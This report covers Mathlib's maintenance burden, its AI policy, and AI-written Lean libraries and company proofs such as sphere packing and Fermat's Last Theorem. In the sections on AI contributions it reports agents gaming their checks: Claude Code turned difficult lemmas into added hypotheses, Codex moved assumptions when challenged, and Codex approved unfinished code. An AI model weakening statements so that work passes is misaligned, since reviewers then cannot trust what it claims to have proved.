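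Faster reviewing shortens the queue only while reviewers finish more rounds than arrive. If they finished ten more rounds than arrived each week, the queue would take about 16 weeks to fall from 300 pull requests to 137. A 10% rise in arrivals is more worrying, and AI tools make it plausible. If reviewers kept finishing 150 rounds a week, the queue would grow by 15 a week. After a year it would hold about 1,080 pull requests, and a new one would wait about seven weeks.

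The Lean Community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* helps people find neglected pull requests. GitHub, which hosts Mathlib's code, shows only when somebody last touched a pull request, and even a passing comment resets that date. Filippo Nuccio pointed out in 2022 that sorting by this date puts a pull request that its author keeps improving behind one that nobody has touched. The dashboard instead adds up the total time each pull request has spent in review. It has separate pages for reviewers, for maintainers with little time and for authors who want to know why their pull request isn't on the queue.

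People still have to act on what the dashboard shows. In April 2025 Rothgang (2025), in *Starting a triage team*, asked for volunteers to take turns spending about an hour a week on stale pull requests. He wrote that a simple question is often enough to get one moving. Assigning reviewers automatically has also helped, because it makes one person responsible, but somebody has to step in when that person doesn't respond.

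### Upkeep

When Mathlib's maintainers accept a piece of code, they agree to keep it working indefinitely. Lean changes every month and Mathlib changes every day, so even a correct proof can stop compiling and need repairs that don't show up in a count of theorems.

*Deprecation.* Maintainers often rename theorems to fit the naming rules or to make room for a more general version. Deleting the old name immediately would break every project that uses it, so they keep it for several months with a marker like this:

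```
@[deprecated (since := "2026-05-13")]
alias old_name := new_name
```

Code that uses a declaration's old name still compiles, but with a warning that gives the new name. Renamed files are harder to handle, because Lean looks for imported files before it can show such a warning. Mathlib therefore keeps a file under the old name that directs people to the new location.

*Linters.* In 2025 Baanen and colleagues counted 53 linters, 36 that check each command as the user writes it and 17 that check finished code. A few examples show the range:

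| Linter | What it catches |
|---|---|
| `unusedVariable` | a hypothesis that the proof never uses, which often means that the theorem is more general than its author thought |
| `directoryDependency` | an accidental import from an unrelated area of mathematics |
| `setOption` | a raised time limit that applies to a whole file instead of one slow proof |
| `missingEnd` | an unclosed section, whose assumptions can leak into later theorems if someone moves the code |
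| `papercut` (a prototype) | subtraction of natural numbers where the result might be cut off at 0, as in 3 − 5 = 0 |

The `flexible` linter looks for proofs that work today but will probably break later:

```
simp                -- simplifies the goal as far as it can
rw [Nat.mul_add]    -- needs the goal to contain a * (b + c)
```

The tactic `simp` applies thousands of simplification rules from across Mathlib. If someone adds a rule in another file, `simp` may leave the goal in a different form, and a later `rw` will fail if the expression it rewrites is no longer there. The linter therefore flags cases where a tactic that needs the goal in an exact form follows one with an unpredictable result. It exempts tactics such as `ring`, whose results are more regular.

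Some of the largest gains in Mathlib's build speed have come from redesigning type classes, which record that a type has a certain structure. They let a user apply a theorem about all groups to the integers without having to state that the integers form a group. Lean searches for this information each time, and the search became slow as Mathlib grew.

One cause was the practice of combining several structures in a single class. Mathlib had a class for a commutative monoid (a set with a well-behaved operation, such as addition) whose elements also have a compatible order. Yuyang Zhao's redesign replaced it with separate parts:

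```
before    [OrderedCommMonoid M]
after     [CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

With four algebraic structures and three kinds of order, the old design could need 12 combined classes. The new one needs the seven basic classes and one more to state that the order and the operation are compatible. Under the old design, a search for an ordinary commutative monoid also went through all the ordered versions, since any of them would have supplied one. The redesign cut the time for these searches by 20% and sped up the whole build by 6%. Anne Baanen's similar change to the classes for functions reduced the number of instructions in a build by 19%.

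Mathlib also measures how every accepted change affects its speed, and a bot reports any measurement that moves by 5% or more. In December 2025 a new system called radar took over these measurements, as its developer announced on Lean's Zulip.

### The port from Lean 3 to Lean 4

Mathlib's biggest maintenance task so far was the port to Lean 4. Mario Carneiro wrote a program called mathport that translated what it could of the old code, and a small group rebuilt the common tactics. From the autumn of 2022, volunteers repaired the translations, averaging about a dozen files a day for ten months.

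The people porting Mathlib to Lean 4 often worked around a problem and left a comment explaining it. When the port finished in the summer of 2023, the library contained well over 5,000 of these porting notes. Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt because they save time at first but create more work later. Pietro Monticone sorted the notes in early 2024. A year later, Baanen, Morrison and Commelin dealt with over two thirds of them, leaving about 1,500. They could often do so because Lean 4 had gained the missing features.

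Changes in Lean keep adding new debt. Mathlib has a test version that follows Lean's nightly releases, and when a change forces an awkward workaround, the maintainers mark it with a similar note. A script counts all of this debt every week and posts the result on Zulip. Baanen and colleagues admit that the count encourages people to work on the debt it includes and neglect the rest, such as badly organized folders and unwritten policies, which they list separately. The Lean FRO's plan for its second year included reducing Mathlib's debt enough for the library to grow to 10 million lines.

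### Who does the work

In June 2026, 18 of the 28 maintainers worked only for universities or public research institutes. Five worked for the Mathlib Initiative, three for the Lean FRO and two for AI companies, Google DeepMind and Harmonic. At least eight therefore had an employer whose purpose is to support Lean or Mathlib, though three of them also held university posts.

It is hard to say how much of the reviewing is unpaid. Baanen and colleagues say that many contributors are volunteers or treat Mathlib as a side project, and that most maintainers also have to teach, supervise students or do administrative work. If each of the 150 weekly review rounds takes a reviewer half an hour to an hour, reviewing amounts to two to four full-time jobs. This doesn't include work on the linters, refactoring or the dashboard, which is about 5,500 lines of code.

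Academic careers seem to reward formalizing mathematics, but not reviewing other people's code. Baanen and Eric Wieser both wrote doctoral theses on formalizing mathematics and now have jobs in the field. Floris van Doorn is a professor of formal mathematics in Bonn, where Rothgang has a publicly funded research post. Somebody who reviews 200 pull requests, however, usually has no publication to show for it. Baanen and colleagues did publish a paper on their maintenance work, but they remark that there is little research on maintaining large libraries.

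Nuccio, now a maintainer, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that formalizing mathematics produces real scientific output, whose content is the understanding gained. A maintainer still has to argue this, which suggests that it is not yet generally accepted.

Contributors on Lean's Zulip mostly describe the strain with resignation. Kevin Buzzard, a maintainer, told a newcomer there that some of his own pull requests had gone a month without review and then "just randomly get merged." He didn't mind because he wasn't in a hurry, but a doctoral student with a deadline might. Violeta Hernández wrote that a review shouldn't take more than two weeks, except for large pull requests. In the same discussion, David Loeffler recommended reviewing other people's work to persuade them to review yours. The triage volunteers are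 short of time as well, and one reported that a hectic week had kept him from starting his turn.

During the crisis of 2022, Damiano Testa said that review could be slower than authors wanted but usually left him happier with the result. Reviews also teach newcomers how to write good Lean code, and some of those newcomers later become reviewers.

### One library or many

Unlike Mathlib, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs accepts separate articles, each with its own authors, much as a journal does. Authors can choose their own definitions, even if another article already has similar ones. In 2025 the Archive had 4.8 million lines and Mathlib had 1.9 million, although about half of the Archive's articles concern particular algorithms.

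Under the looser model, authors don't have to wait while reviewers discuss the most general form of a definition. A specialist can publish a result that is useful to twenty people without asking volunteers to maintain it forever. Authors also get a publication with their names on it, which helps them get academic credit.

Its main weakness is that separately designed parts may not fit together. The essay *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rushed effort to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. In Alonso's summary of their position (*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, 2026), a poor formalization is worse than none, and formal code nobody uses is worth little. Six of the essay's seven signatories are Mathlib maintainers, so they are defending their own way of working, but they also have more experience than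 almost anyone of repairing bad designs. The speed improvements support their argument. Zhao and Baanen could redesign basic classes throughout Mathlib because it is one library with one set of conventions. With hundreds of independent libraries, each author would have had to adopt the new design separately.

Existing Lean projects outside Mathlib can also be hard to use together. If one library works with the March version of Mathlib and another with the June version, a third project can't use both until somebody updates the first. In its roadmap, the Mathlib Initiative says this has made it impossible to build on several such libraries at once, and promises standards and tools for coordinating updates. Isabelle's users have had tools for some time that test how a change affects the projects that depend on it. Lean had no such tools in 2025, though the Lean FRO was planning them. Isabelle's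 Archive of Formal Proofs leaves design to the authors but coordinates much of the upkeep, and Lean could do the same for the libraries around Mathlib.

In practice Lean already uses a mixture. Large projects such as Buzzard's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem have their own repositories, and contributors later move the generally useful parts into Mathlib. Morrison and Commelin have proposed a much looser arrangement, a library for AI-generated proofs with no human review. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, quotes the proposed library's rule for updates, under which every file that fails to compile with a new version of Lean would be deleted until somebody repairs it. The blogger fears that large parts of the library would regularly disappear. Mathlib avoids this only because people make the repairs.

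Strict review seems worth the wait for definitions and general lemmas, because a mistake in one affects everything built on it and gets harder to fix over time. The case is much weaker for a long proof of a single theorem that few people will import. A separate library can hold that proof just as well if somebody keeps it compatible with Mathlib.

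## AI-written contributions and the libraries built to hold them

Urban's topology experiment produced formal mathematics for less than a dollar per thousand lines. Anyone can now generate a long Lean proof at a similar price and send it to Mathlib, where people still have to review and maintain it. AI has been much better at proving theorems than at writing definitions and lemmas that others can build on.

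### A finished proof under expert review

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, examined how much of an AI-written proof a library could use. They chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in graduate algebraic geometry. It concerns cohomology groups, which roughly measure how far data that fit together locally fail to do so over a whole space. There is one group for each whole number n. The theorem says that, for a large class of spaces, the nth group is zero whenever n exceeds the dimension of the space.

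The two researchers wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, so the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by redefining something. They then gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. Between March 27 and April 4, 2026, it produced about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. One of the researchers, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, spent the next week reviewing the result as library code. AI agents then worked through the expert's complaints for about two weeks, and the expert reviewed the code again.

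The proof had the right structure, which the researchers call remarkable. The definitions were bad. The agent had made 62 of its own, and the expert judged that it had done exactly one of them correctly. That one describes how a closed subset sits inside a space, and the agent probably copied its design from Mathlib's version for open subsets. Another had roughly this form:

```
def BelowDim (n : ℕ) (X : TopCat) : Prop :=
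  n < topologicalKrullDim X
```

`BelowDim n X` only gives a new name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of X. But tactics such as `simp` depend on how a goal is written, so a rule about `<` won't apply to `BelowDim n X` until somebody unfolds the definition. Another definition had a misleading name and duplicated one already in Mathlib. Others were too narrow. For example, the agent defined one construction only for abelian groups because the proof needed nothing more, and anyone who wants it for rings will have to start again or prove that the two versions agree.

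The second review found that the agents had fixed most complaints with a clear end point, such as renaming a file or removing an unnecessary hypothesis from a theorem. The definitions had not noticeably improved. The expert had also asked for an API for cohomology, meaning a set of basic lemmas that let people use a definition without looking inside it. The agents wrote one, and later files became much cleaner. However, they added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, while a person would have looked for a few central properties, and the file grew to almost 800 lines.

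Ilin and Nugent conclude that developers should have an expert review the definitions and statements after a proof compiles, and measure how well the AI responds. They suggest that experts concentrate on design and leave narrow repairs to agents. Their evidence comes from one theorem and one reviewer, who was also an author, and models have improved since the spring. The Claude usage would have cost about $13,000 at list prices, though a $200 subscription covered it. The work also took a week of the expert's time.

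A reviewer also has to watch for assumptions that don't belong in the theorem. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Ilin's account of an earlier project, reports that when Claude Code reached a difficult lemma, it tended to add the lemma to the main theorem as a hypothesis. The theorem accumulated 42 hypotheses before repeated human complaints reduced the number to 12, and the code compiled throughout.

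### Mathlib's rules on AI

Mathlib doesn't ban AI. Its present rules go back to September 2025, when Rothgang (2025) suggested in *policy proposal* that authors disclose AI use in pull request descriptions. He explained that he would review the code differently because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought this was irrelevant, since nobody asks whether an author had help from a friend. Niels Voss worried that authors would hide AI use if reviewers held it against them. Violeta Hernández favored disclosure because AI makes decisions that the author may not even notice. Rothgang posted a draft in December and revised it in January.

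Lean Community's contribution guide now asks contributors to say which tools they used and how. They must understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code. The guide also asks them to consider whether they need AI, given the ethical, ecological and legal concerns. It says that "as of March 2026," AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards, and that a pull request from someone unwilling to learn Lean takes the maintainers more effort than it is worth. The judgment about quality may need updating as models improve. The requirement that contributors understand their code has a more lasting justification, because someone who can't explain a definition can't discuss it with a reviewer.

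AI's effect on the length of the queue is less clear. The guide gives just under 2,000 open pull requests for September 2025, about twice the number in August 2024, although another count from 2025 was nearer 1,500. The blogger thequantummilkman believes AI tools are partly responsible for the rise, but admits finding no statistics over time, only maintainers' reports of more spam. All these counts predate the agents of 2026, so they don't measure those agents' effect.

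### An automated reviewer

AI might also take over some of the reviewing. In February 2026 Joseph Myers suggested on Zulip that it could handle the mechanical parts of review that are still too vague for a linter to check. Morrison replied that a tool for this already existed (*botbaki*, 2026). Anyone can request a review by writing `@botbaki review` on a pull request, then rate the bot's remarks with a comment or an emoji. Another program uses the ratings to revise the bot's instructions.

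Sébastien Gouëzel tried it immediately, but it didn't respond because the program that receives requests had stopped. Once Morrison restarted it, botbaki found two real mistakes, a misnamed lemma and a repeated command. It also made two bad suggestions. One was to replace a `simp` at the end of a proof with `simp only`, which uses just the rules the author lists. Mathlib's reviewers usually discourage this, since no later step depends on what `simp` leaves behind. The other, which Myers noticed, was to use `omega`, a tactic that contributors now avoid.

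Gouëzel still called the result "quite nice" and thought the bot worth pursuing if feedback would improve it. One review is very little evidence, but both of its successes were mechanical. Judging a design is harder, and the MathlibPR test results were discouraging, with Codex approving most of the unfinished code.

### From sloplib to Lean Pool

On the same day, Buzzard (2026) asked in *sloplib* what would happen if a library stopped insisting on quality. He imagined a copy of Mathlib that AI keeps up to date and keeps extending with badly written proofs, perhaps ten times as long as an expert's. His own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem needed a lot of material on elliptic curves, and progress was slow. AI also couldn't work in Lean on the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures centered on number theory, because nobody had formalized enough of the definitions to state the problems.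 He wrote that most maintainers seemed horrified by the idea, but that he had no coherent argument against it.

The replies supplied several:

- Myers thought the excess length would multiply. If an AI writes ten times too much at each level of a development, a proof with three levels becomes a thousand times too long.
- Anne Baanen expected such a library to need a lot of powerful machines just to compile.
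- Bryan Wang expected AI companies to keep private copies instead of cooperating, especially with a famous open problem in sight.
- Chris Birkbeck feared that nobody would bother to write a good version of something sloplib already contained, or get proper credit for it.

Shreyas Srinivas described a failed attempt to have Codex formalize a well-known theorem about distributed computing. The definitions went well at first. Then the agent added very strong assumptions to important lemmas, and when he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Buzzard asked how Srinivas knew that a better AI wouldn't solve the problem. The long proofs that AI companies released in the autumn suggest that Buzzard was largely right about proving theorems, though they don't show whether others can reuse the code.

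Morrison and Commelin had already designed something similar in late 2025, called merely-true, but had not launched it when Buzzard posted. Under its proposed rules, a program would merge any pull request that builds and contains no `sorry` and no new axiom. Contributors could rewrite or delete each other's work. The rules guard against abuse mainly by requiring every account to belong to an identifiable person, laboratory or company, and by imposing longer and longer suspensions on anyone who takes part in an edit war. The blogger thequantummilkman says AI start-ups might prefer to keep their results to themselves and take full credit for them. The blogger would also allow `sorry`, so that the library could hold known theorems that AI can state but not yet prove.

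Lean Pool does more to maintain the code it holds. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes the library as a formal counterpart to a preprint server, and discloses that AI wrote almost all of the paper except for one page. Agents search for finished Lean projects with suitable licenses, and people can also submit projects. An agent updates each project to the current versions of Lean and Mathlib. The project must then pass Mathlib's linters, contain no `sorry`, and use only the three standard axioms. A language model has usually checked whether the statements match the claimed results. In the archive Ilin analyzed, people had written 70 of the 211 projects, AI had written 102, and the rest were mixed.

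The archive's records help answer Buzzard's question about whether such a library would collapse. The move to Lean 4.31 broke 44 of the 59 projects then in the archive, and a later update broke 100 of 143. Another update broke 3 of 148. Agents repaired the failures each time, although the latest upgrade needed further work after the first round of repairs. Under merely-true's rule, the broken files and every file that imported them would have disappeared until somebody restored them. So far, AI has kept a large collection compiling, but that doesn't show that the definitions are right.

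Reviewing has been harder to sustain. The earlier AI reviews cost a median of $0.20 each. Six later reviews by a newer system cost a median of $89.03 each at list prices, and the service has since paused. Nobody independently checked how accurate the reviews were.

Lean Pool has grown quickly. Ilin's September paper reports 3.2 million lines, and a later count on the archive's *lean-pool* page in Lean's package index gives 406 projects and 14.9 million lines. If the older projects have stayed the same length, the newer ones average about 60,000 lines, four times the older average.

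### How Tau Ceti works

Lean Pool's projects are mostly independent of one another, whereas Tau Ceti is meant to be a single connected library, like Mathlib. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating it with academic and industry groups. AI writes all the Lean code in the library, but people decide what it should cover. The project's page, Tau Ceti, describes the process:

1. People write roadmaps, mostly in ordinary language, for areas such as partial differential equations or reductive algebraic groups. Other people review every change to them. Both may use AI for help.
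2. A contributor runs an agent, which looks for maintenance and reviews to do before it starts on new mathematics. By default it avoids anything that another contributor has claimed.
3. The agent opens a pull request with at most 3,000 new lines, and automatic checks look for problems such as missing documentation.
4. AI reviewers examine the code using rubrics that people wrote. The rubrics cover correctness, generality, reuse, naming and several other things. They tell the reviewer to look actively for faults, such as a theorem that is true only because its hypotheses can never hold. The reviewer then approves the code, asks for changes or blocks it.
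5. Before a merge, Tau Ceti's servers test the code with the rest of the library and audit every axiom it depends on, including those it inherits from other files.

Contributors currently start the reviews themselves, and can run them on their own Claude or Codex subscriptions. The review software ignores personal settings so that the result doesn't depend on whose computer it runs on. The project also audits the security of particular versions, such as nightly snapshots, and tells other projects to use only the audited versions.

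Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and regularly updates to its newest version, but contributes nothing back. Mathlib's contributors may take material from Tau Ceti, improve it and submit it themselves. This keeps large amounts of AI-written code out of Mathlib's queue, because a person must first decide that the material is worth improving and submitting.

In November, *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) put Tau Ceti at 6.5 million lines and 366,101 declarations, which include definitions and theorems, compared with 2.36 million lines and 254,173 declarations for the version of Mathlib it measured. If the limit of 3,000 lines per pull request has always applied, Tau Ceti must have merged over 2,100 pull requests, about as many as Mathlib merges in half a year. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a larger, separate AI-written library the same month,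 with some 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Wang had feared that companies would keep everything private, but they have published some of their work, though not all in one library.

The founders of Tau Ceti don't expect it to replace Mathlib. They consider curation, clarity and understanding to be human work, and aim only for code that is correct, formal and reusable. They don't expect to learn much about using Lean better, except perhaps about problems of scale. The roadmaps focus on established mathematics and leave recent research to other projects, with special allowances for students.

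The project has, by its own account, hardly any budget. It pays for the first reviews and tests, while contributors pay for the AI that writes their code. Large contributors are eventually supposed to fund reviewing by donating money or AI usage, or by running the reviews on their own models, so that individuals could have their work reviewed for free. The founders acknowledge that the cost of AI may exclude some researchers, and they have no solution yet. All the code is open source.

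### Whether scale exposes wrong definitions

The founders accept that nobody should trust an AI-written definition at first. They argue that mathematicians don't fully trust a new result after peer review either. Trust comes later, when people have proved more theorems on top of it and connected it to other areas. Definitions in a large, fast-growing library might gain this trust quickly.

The opposite worry is that errors will accumulate and other code will come to depend on them. Avigad and colleagues gave a similar warning about rushed formalization. In the sloplib discussion, Srinivas added that future models will learn from whatever code is most plentiful. If most of it consists of poorly connected definitions, the models may get worse at writing good ones.

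Building on a definition exposes some errors. If a definition is too strict, some expected theorem will be false, and an agent that can't prove it may discover why. A definition that is too loose may never cause a failure, as with a list of finite simple groups that includes some extra ones. An agent can also avoid the problem by adding a hypothesis, as Claude Code tended to do in Ilin's project. In the Isabelle version of Munkres's textbook, AI proved every result even though the definition of a topology was too weak, and the team found the flaw by reading the code. That project lacked Tau Ceti's adversarial reviews, which might have caught it.

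The argument from scale also requires later work to use the definitions, and here the evidence is mixed. Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two smaller human-written ones. They also measured the one-off proofs that Mathlib's community keeps outside the main library:

| Measure | Mathlib | Mathlib's one-off proofs | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
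| Theorems with at least one such claim | 10% | 31% | 30% |
| Declarations that are type-class instances | 10.7% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Declarations marked private | 1.1% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23% | 19% | 44% |

An intermediate claim is a fact proved inside a longer proof, where no other theorem can cite it. Tau Ceti has over four times as many of these per theorem as Mathlib, but so do the one-off proofs that people wrote, so the number may depend more on a proof's purpose than on its author. The differences in the last three rows are harder to attribute to purpose. Other files can't use a private declaration. An instance lets Lean apply general theorems to a new structure automatically, so fewer instances mean more work for the next user. The user has to supply explicit arguments by hand.

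Tau Ceti comes out better on actual reuse. About 42% of its text is in declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% for Mathlib and 43% for PhysLib, a human-written physics library. The comparison doesn't control for subject or age, and Mathlib has had years of refactoring. Asher and Pellegrino also haven't tested whether their measurements improve when somebody improves the code. These measurements don't give an error rate for Tau Ceti's definitions, which would help most to settle the argument.

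*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a compromise for its own field, in which people check that the formal statements match the intended mathematics but nobody reads the proofs. Whether this is practical depends on how long a statement takes to check, and participants in the sloplib discussion disagreed about that. Buzzard thought checking the important definitions would not take much time. Chris Henson, who mostly reads formal computer science, said he spends considerable effort on any definition that AI helped write.

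Reading all of Tau Ceti's declarations would take one person about three years of full-time work at one minute each, or about fifteen years at five minutes each. The real figure should be much lower, because a reader could skip most of the lemmas, which are true even if they are awkward. The field spent 20 work-years on the Kepler conjecture, so it could manage this much reading if someone wanted to do it.

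## Dealings between AI companies and the volunteer community

AI companies can use everything in Mathlib without paying or asking. Its license, Apache 2.0, lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. Companies don't have to contribute anything back or mention the volunteers in their announcements. The license dates from 2004 and has no terms on training AI models, so it is unclear whether the duty to keep notices applies to a model trained on the code. Developers still train models on Mathlib, using toolkits such as LeanDojo to extract its proofs.

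Mathlib's definitions may be even more useful to the AI companies. In July 2026 a correspondent told Kevin Buzzard that OpenAI's model Sol had answered a 60-year-old question from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for group schemes, which are groups built out of polynomial equations, and Sol had found one of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page argument and asked for a Lean proof, which Anthropic's Fable wrote within four hours. He writes in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that checking it took him under five minutes, because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

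Companies also use experts' time. A company with a big proof wants a respected mathematician to vouch for it, and few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough. Between May and September 2026, Buzzard examined large proofs from three companies.

The companies give back code, tools, bug reports and money. Harmonic let volunteers use its prover Aristotle, and OpenAI helped find bugs in Lean's kernel. Anthropic offers mathematicians free or discounted subscriptions, and grants that could pay for improvements to Lean or Mathlib. The companies also bring publicity, which has caused more trouble because a company that finishes a volunteer project can get most of the attention.

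### Prime numbers and sphere packing

Large volunteer projects usually start with a blueprint, a map of the proof that lists every statement and what it depends on, so that people can work on separate pieces. Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that his project on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, relied on software engineers with a few free hours on weekends. In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. used its AI system Gauss to formalize a strong version of the theorem in 25,000 lines of code. Gauss had some human help. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. later said that on its next big project, unlike this one, the company hadn't adjusted the blueprint or supplied mathematical hints.

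The next big project was sphere packing, the problem of finding the densest arrangement of equal spheres. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions in 2016 and won a Fields Medal. In early 2024 she began formalizing the proof with Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate who wanted to learn the mathematics from her. She wrote the first blueprint herself. Others joined, and the team wrote the definitions and the main statement:

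```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The left side is the greatest density that a packing in eight dimensions can achieve. The right side is the density of the E8 packing, which fills about 25% of the space.

The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* gives the maintainers' account of what happened next. They welcomed AI and accepted pull requests written with Aristotle and Claude. In the autumn of 2025, Math, Inc. showed them that Gauss had replaced 30 of their `sorry` placeholders with proofs, including one for an integral they had struggled with for months. The company submitted some of this work and then went quiet. On January 30, 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and his doctoral supervisor, Jeremy Avigad, and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. When Hariharan suggested finishing the eight-dimensional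 case first, Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

Gauss finished formalizing the eight-dimensional proof in five days; the team had expected the remaining work to take another six months. According to Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Gauss started from the team's blueprint and 20,000 lines of code and produced a total of 80,000 lines, which a later pass cut to 60,000. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, working from the published paper without a blueprint, though the argument builds on the eight-dimensional one. The whole formalization peaked at 500,000 lines and came down to about 200,000 after Gauss tidied its own code, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

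### Who gets the credit

Matthew Ballard calls what the company did "drive-by proving." Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, describes two worries that followed. One was that the company would present the result as a success for AI alone, when it rested on almost two years of planning by people who were mostly early in their careers. The bigger worry, in his view, was that the company would declare the project done. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so he calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless." The team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, and few people would want to spend months revising code for a project that the world thought was finished.

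Hariharan says in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that part of the formalization was supposed to become a student's undergraduate thesis. In the same article, Poiroux says the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. He admits that "in the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences."

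Volunteers then spent several weeks checking that Gauss hadn't altered any definitions, added axioms or used metaprograms to cheat, and they announced the result jointly with the company in February. In its statement, Math, Inc. says that Gauss "helped" to verify the theorem, and credits the team for the blueprint and the definitions.

The code still needed a lot of work. Hariharan (2026) invited questions on Zulip in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, and Buzzard asked whether Gauss had made any important definitions of its own. Chris Birkbeck used Codex to list the new definitions, and it found 161. Most were trivial, and few had supporting lemmas. One that did was a less general version of a definition already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues add that Gauss would write proofs hundreds of lines long, but would also write out a proof that 4 = 2 + 2. They found that generating the proof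 had been easier than cutting it down.

A smaller incident shows how the two sides' aims differed. Gauss had proved a general theorem about modular forms, the functions at the center of Viazovska's proof. The main result didn't need this theorem, so it was deleted during the cleanup. Birkbeck wanted it for Mathlib and had to ask for it back. Poiroux restored it in less than an hour.

Math, Inc. was less open about how Gauss had worked. Eric Wieser asked for a record that separated Gauss's changes from human ones. Poiroux answered questions about what people had done and identified the version that Gauss started from, but said he couldn't share any more of the history. The volunteers got the finished code but not the information that might have helped them write better blueprints for AI.

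In April the team was still bringing the code up to standard and investigating how closely it follows the blueprint.

### The Erdős counterexample

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The argument relied on a theorem from global class field theory, a part of number theory. The theorem's proof takes over 100 pages, and nobody had formalized it. Buzzard asked whether a Lean version of the argument existed, and within a week the company Logical Intelligence sent him one that assumed the theorem.

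A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version with no such assumption. He had steered Sol through the whole proof, including the missing number theory, and in three weeks it had written 1.2 million lines, about half the length of Mathlib. Buzzard found some of the code horrible and some decent. In 2025 he had helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory, when the global case "seemed like a fantasy." The closely related local case is the doctoral project of his student Edison Xie. Buzzard doesn't say that Sol's work harmed the thesis, and OpenAI had needed the theorem for its own result. But the episode shows that a company can enter a student's research area unintentionally, because a famous proof depends on results in that area.

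### Fermat's Last Theorem

Next was Buzzard's own project, an effort he has led since 2024 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, with £1 million over five years from EPSRC, a British research funder. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, but had not promised to prove those results.

In early August 2026 Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, set out to see how far Claude could get. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that his group had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind it, says that people and AI agents can both use it to work on parts of a proof in parallel. It helped the agents in three ways:

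- It kept a graph of all the statements and their dependencies, from which each agent could choose what to prove next.
- It stored statements and proofs in separate files, so that Lean had less to compile.
- It attached a description in ordinary language to each statement, so that agents could find and reuse one another's work.

The run lasted from August 7 to August 17. Dozens of agents proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511. The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Peng occasionally told them what to work on first.

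Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics or Lean during the run except for the one-line goal. The finished proof still contains human work. It builds on Mathlib, its opening steps follow the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and 106 of its files are adapted, with credit, from that project and an earlier one, flt-regular. Buzzard notes that the main argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upward. For the smaller odd primes, the proof relies on a result that four mathematicians had already formalized.

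Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof. He saw an email from a stranger about a complete formalization and took the sender for a crank. He later opened the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. As he recounts on the Xena blog, he could compile it only on a machine that Anthropic lent him, where it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib even with 96 cores. He also ran Comparator, which accepted the proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* adds that he had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100 such lines, which only defined a convenient tactic.

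Anthropic announced the proof on September 4. The same day, Buzzard wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from it, since he was already 99.9% sure the proof was right. But he was excited about what it implied for everything else. If AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it can soon check new papers as they appear and expose arguments that rest on results "known to the experts" but never written down.

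Anthropic's formalization went further than Buzzard's grant required, but he still had work to do because he had promised two other things. He is adding the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and writing an interactive document that will let people explore the modern proof. Claude formalized an older proof, from a 1995 exposition, and Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will write such a guide to the modern one.

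Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web estimated a cost of $300,000 by multiplying the run's six billion output tokens by the list price of a comparable model. This estimate leaves out the text the agents read, the failed attempts and the staff, so the full cost at list prices would be higher.

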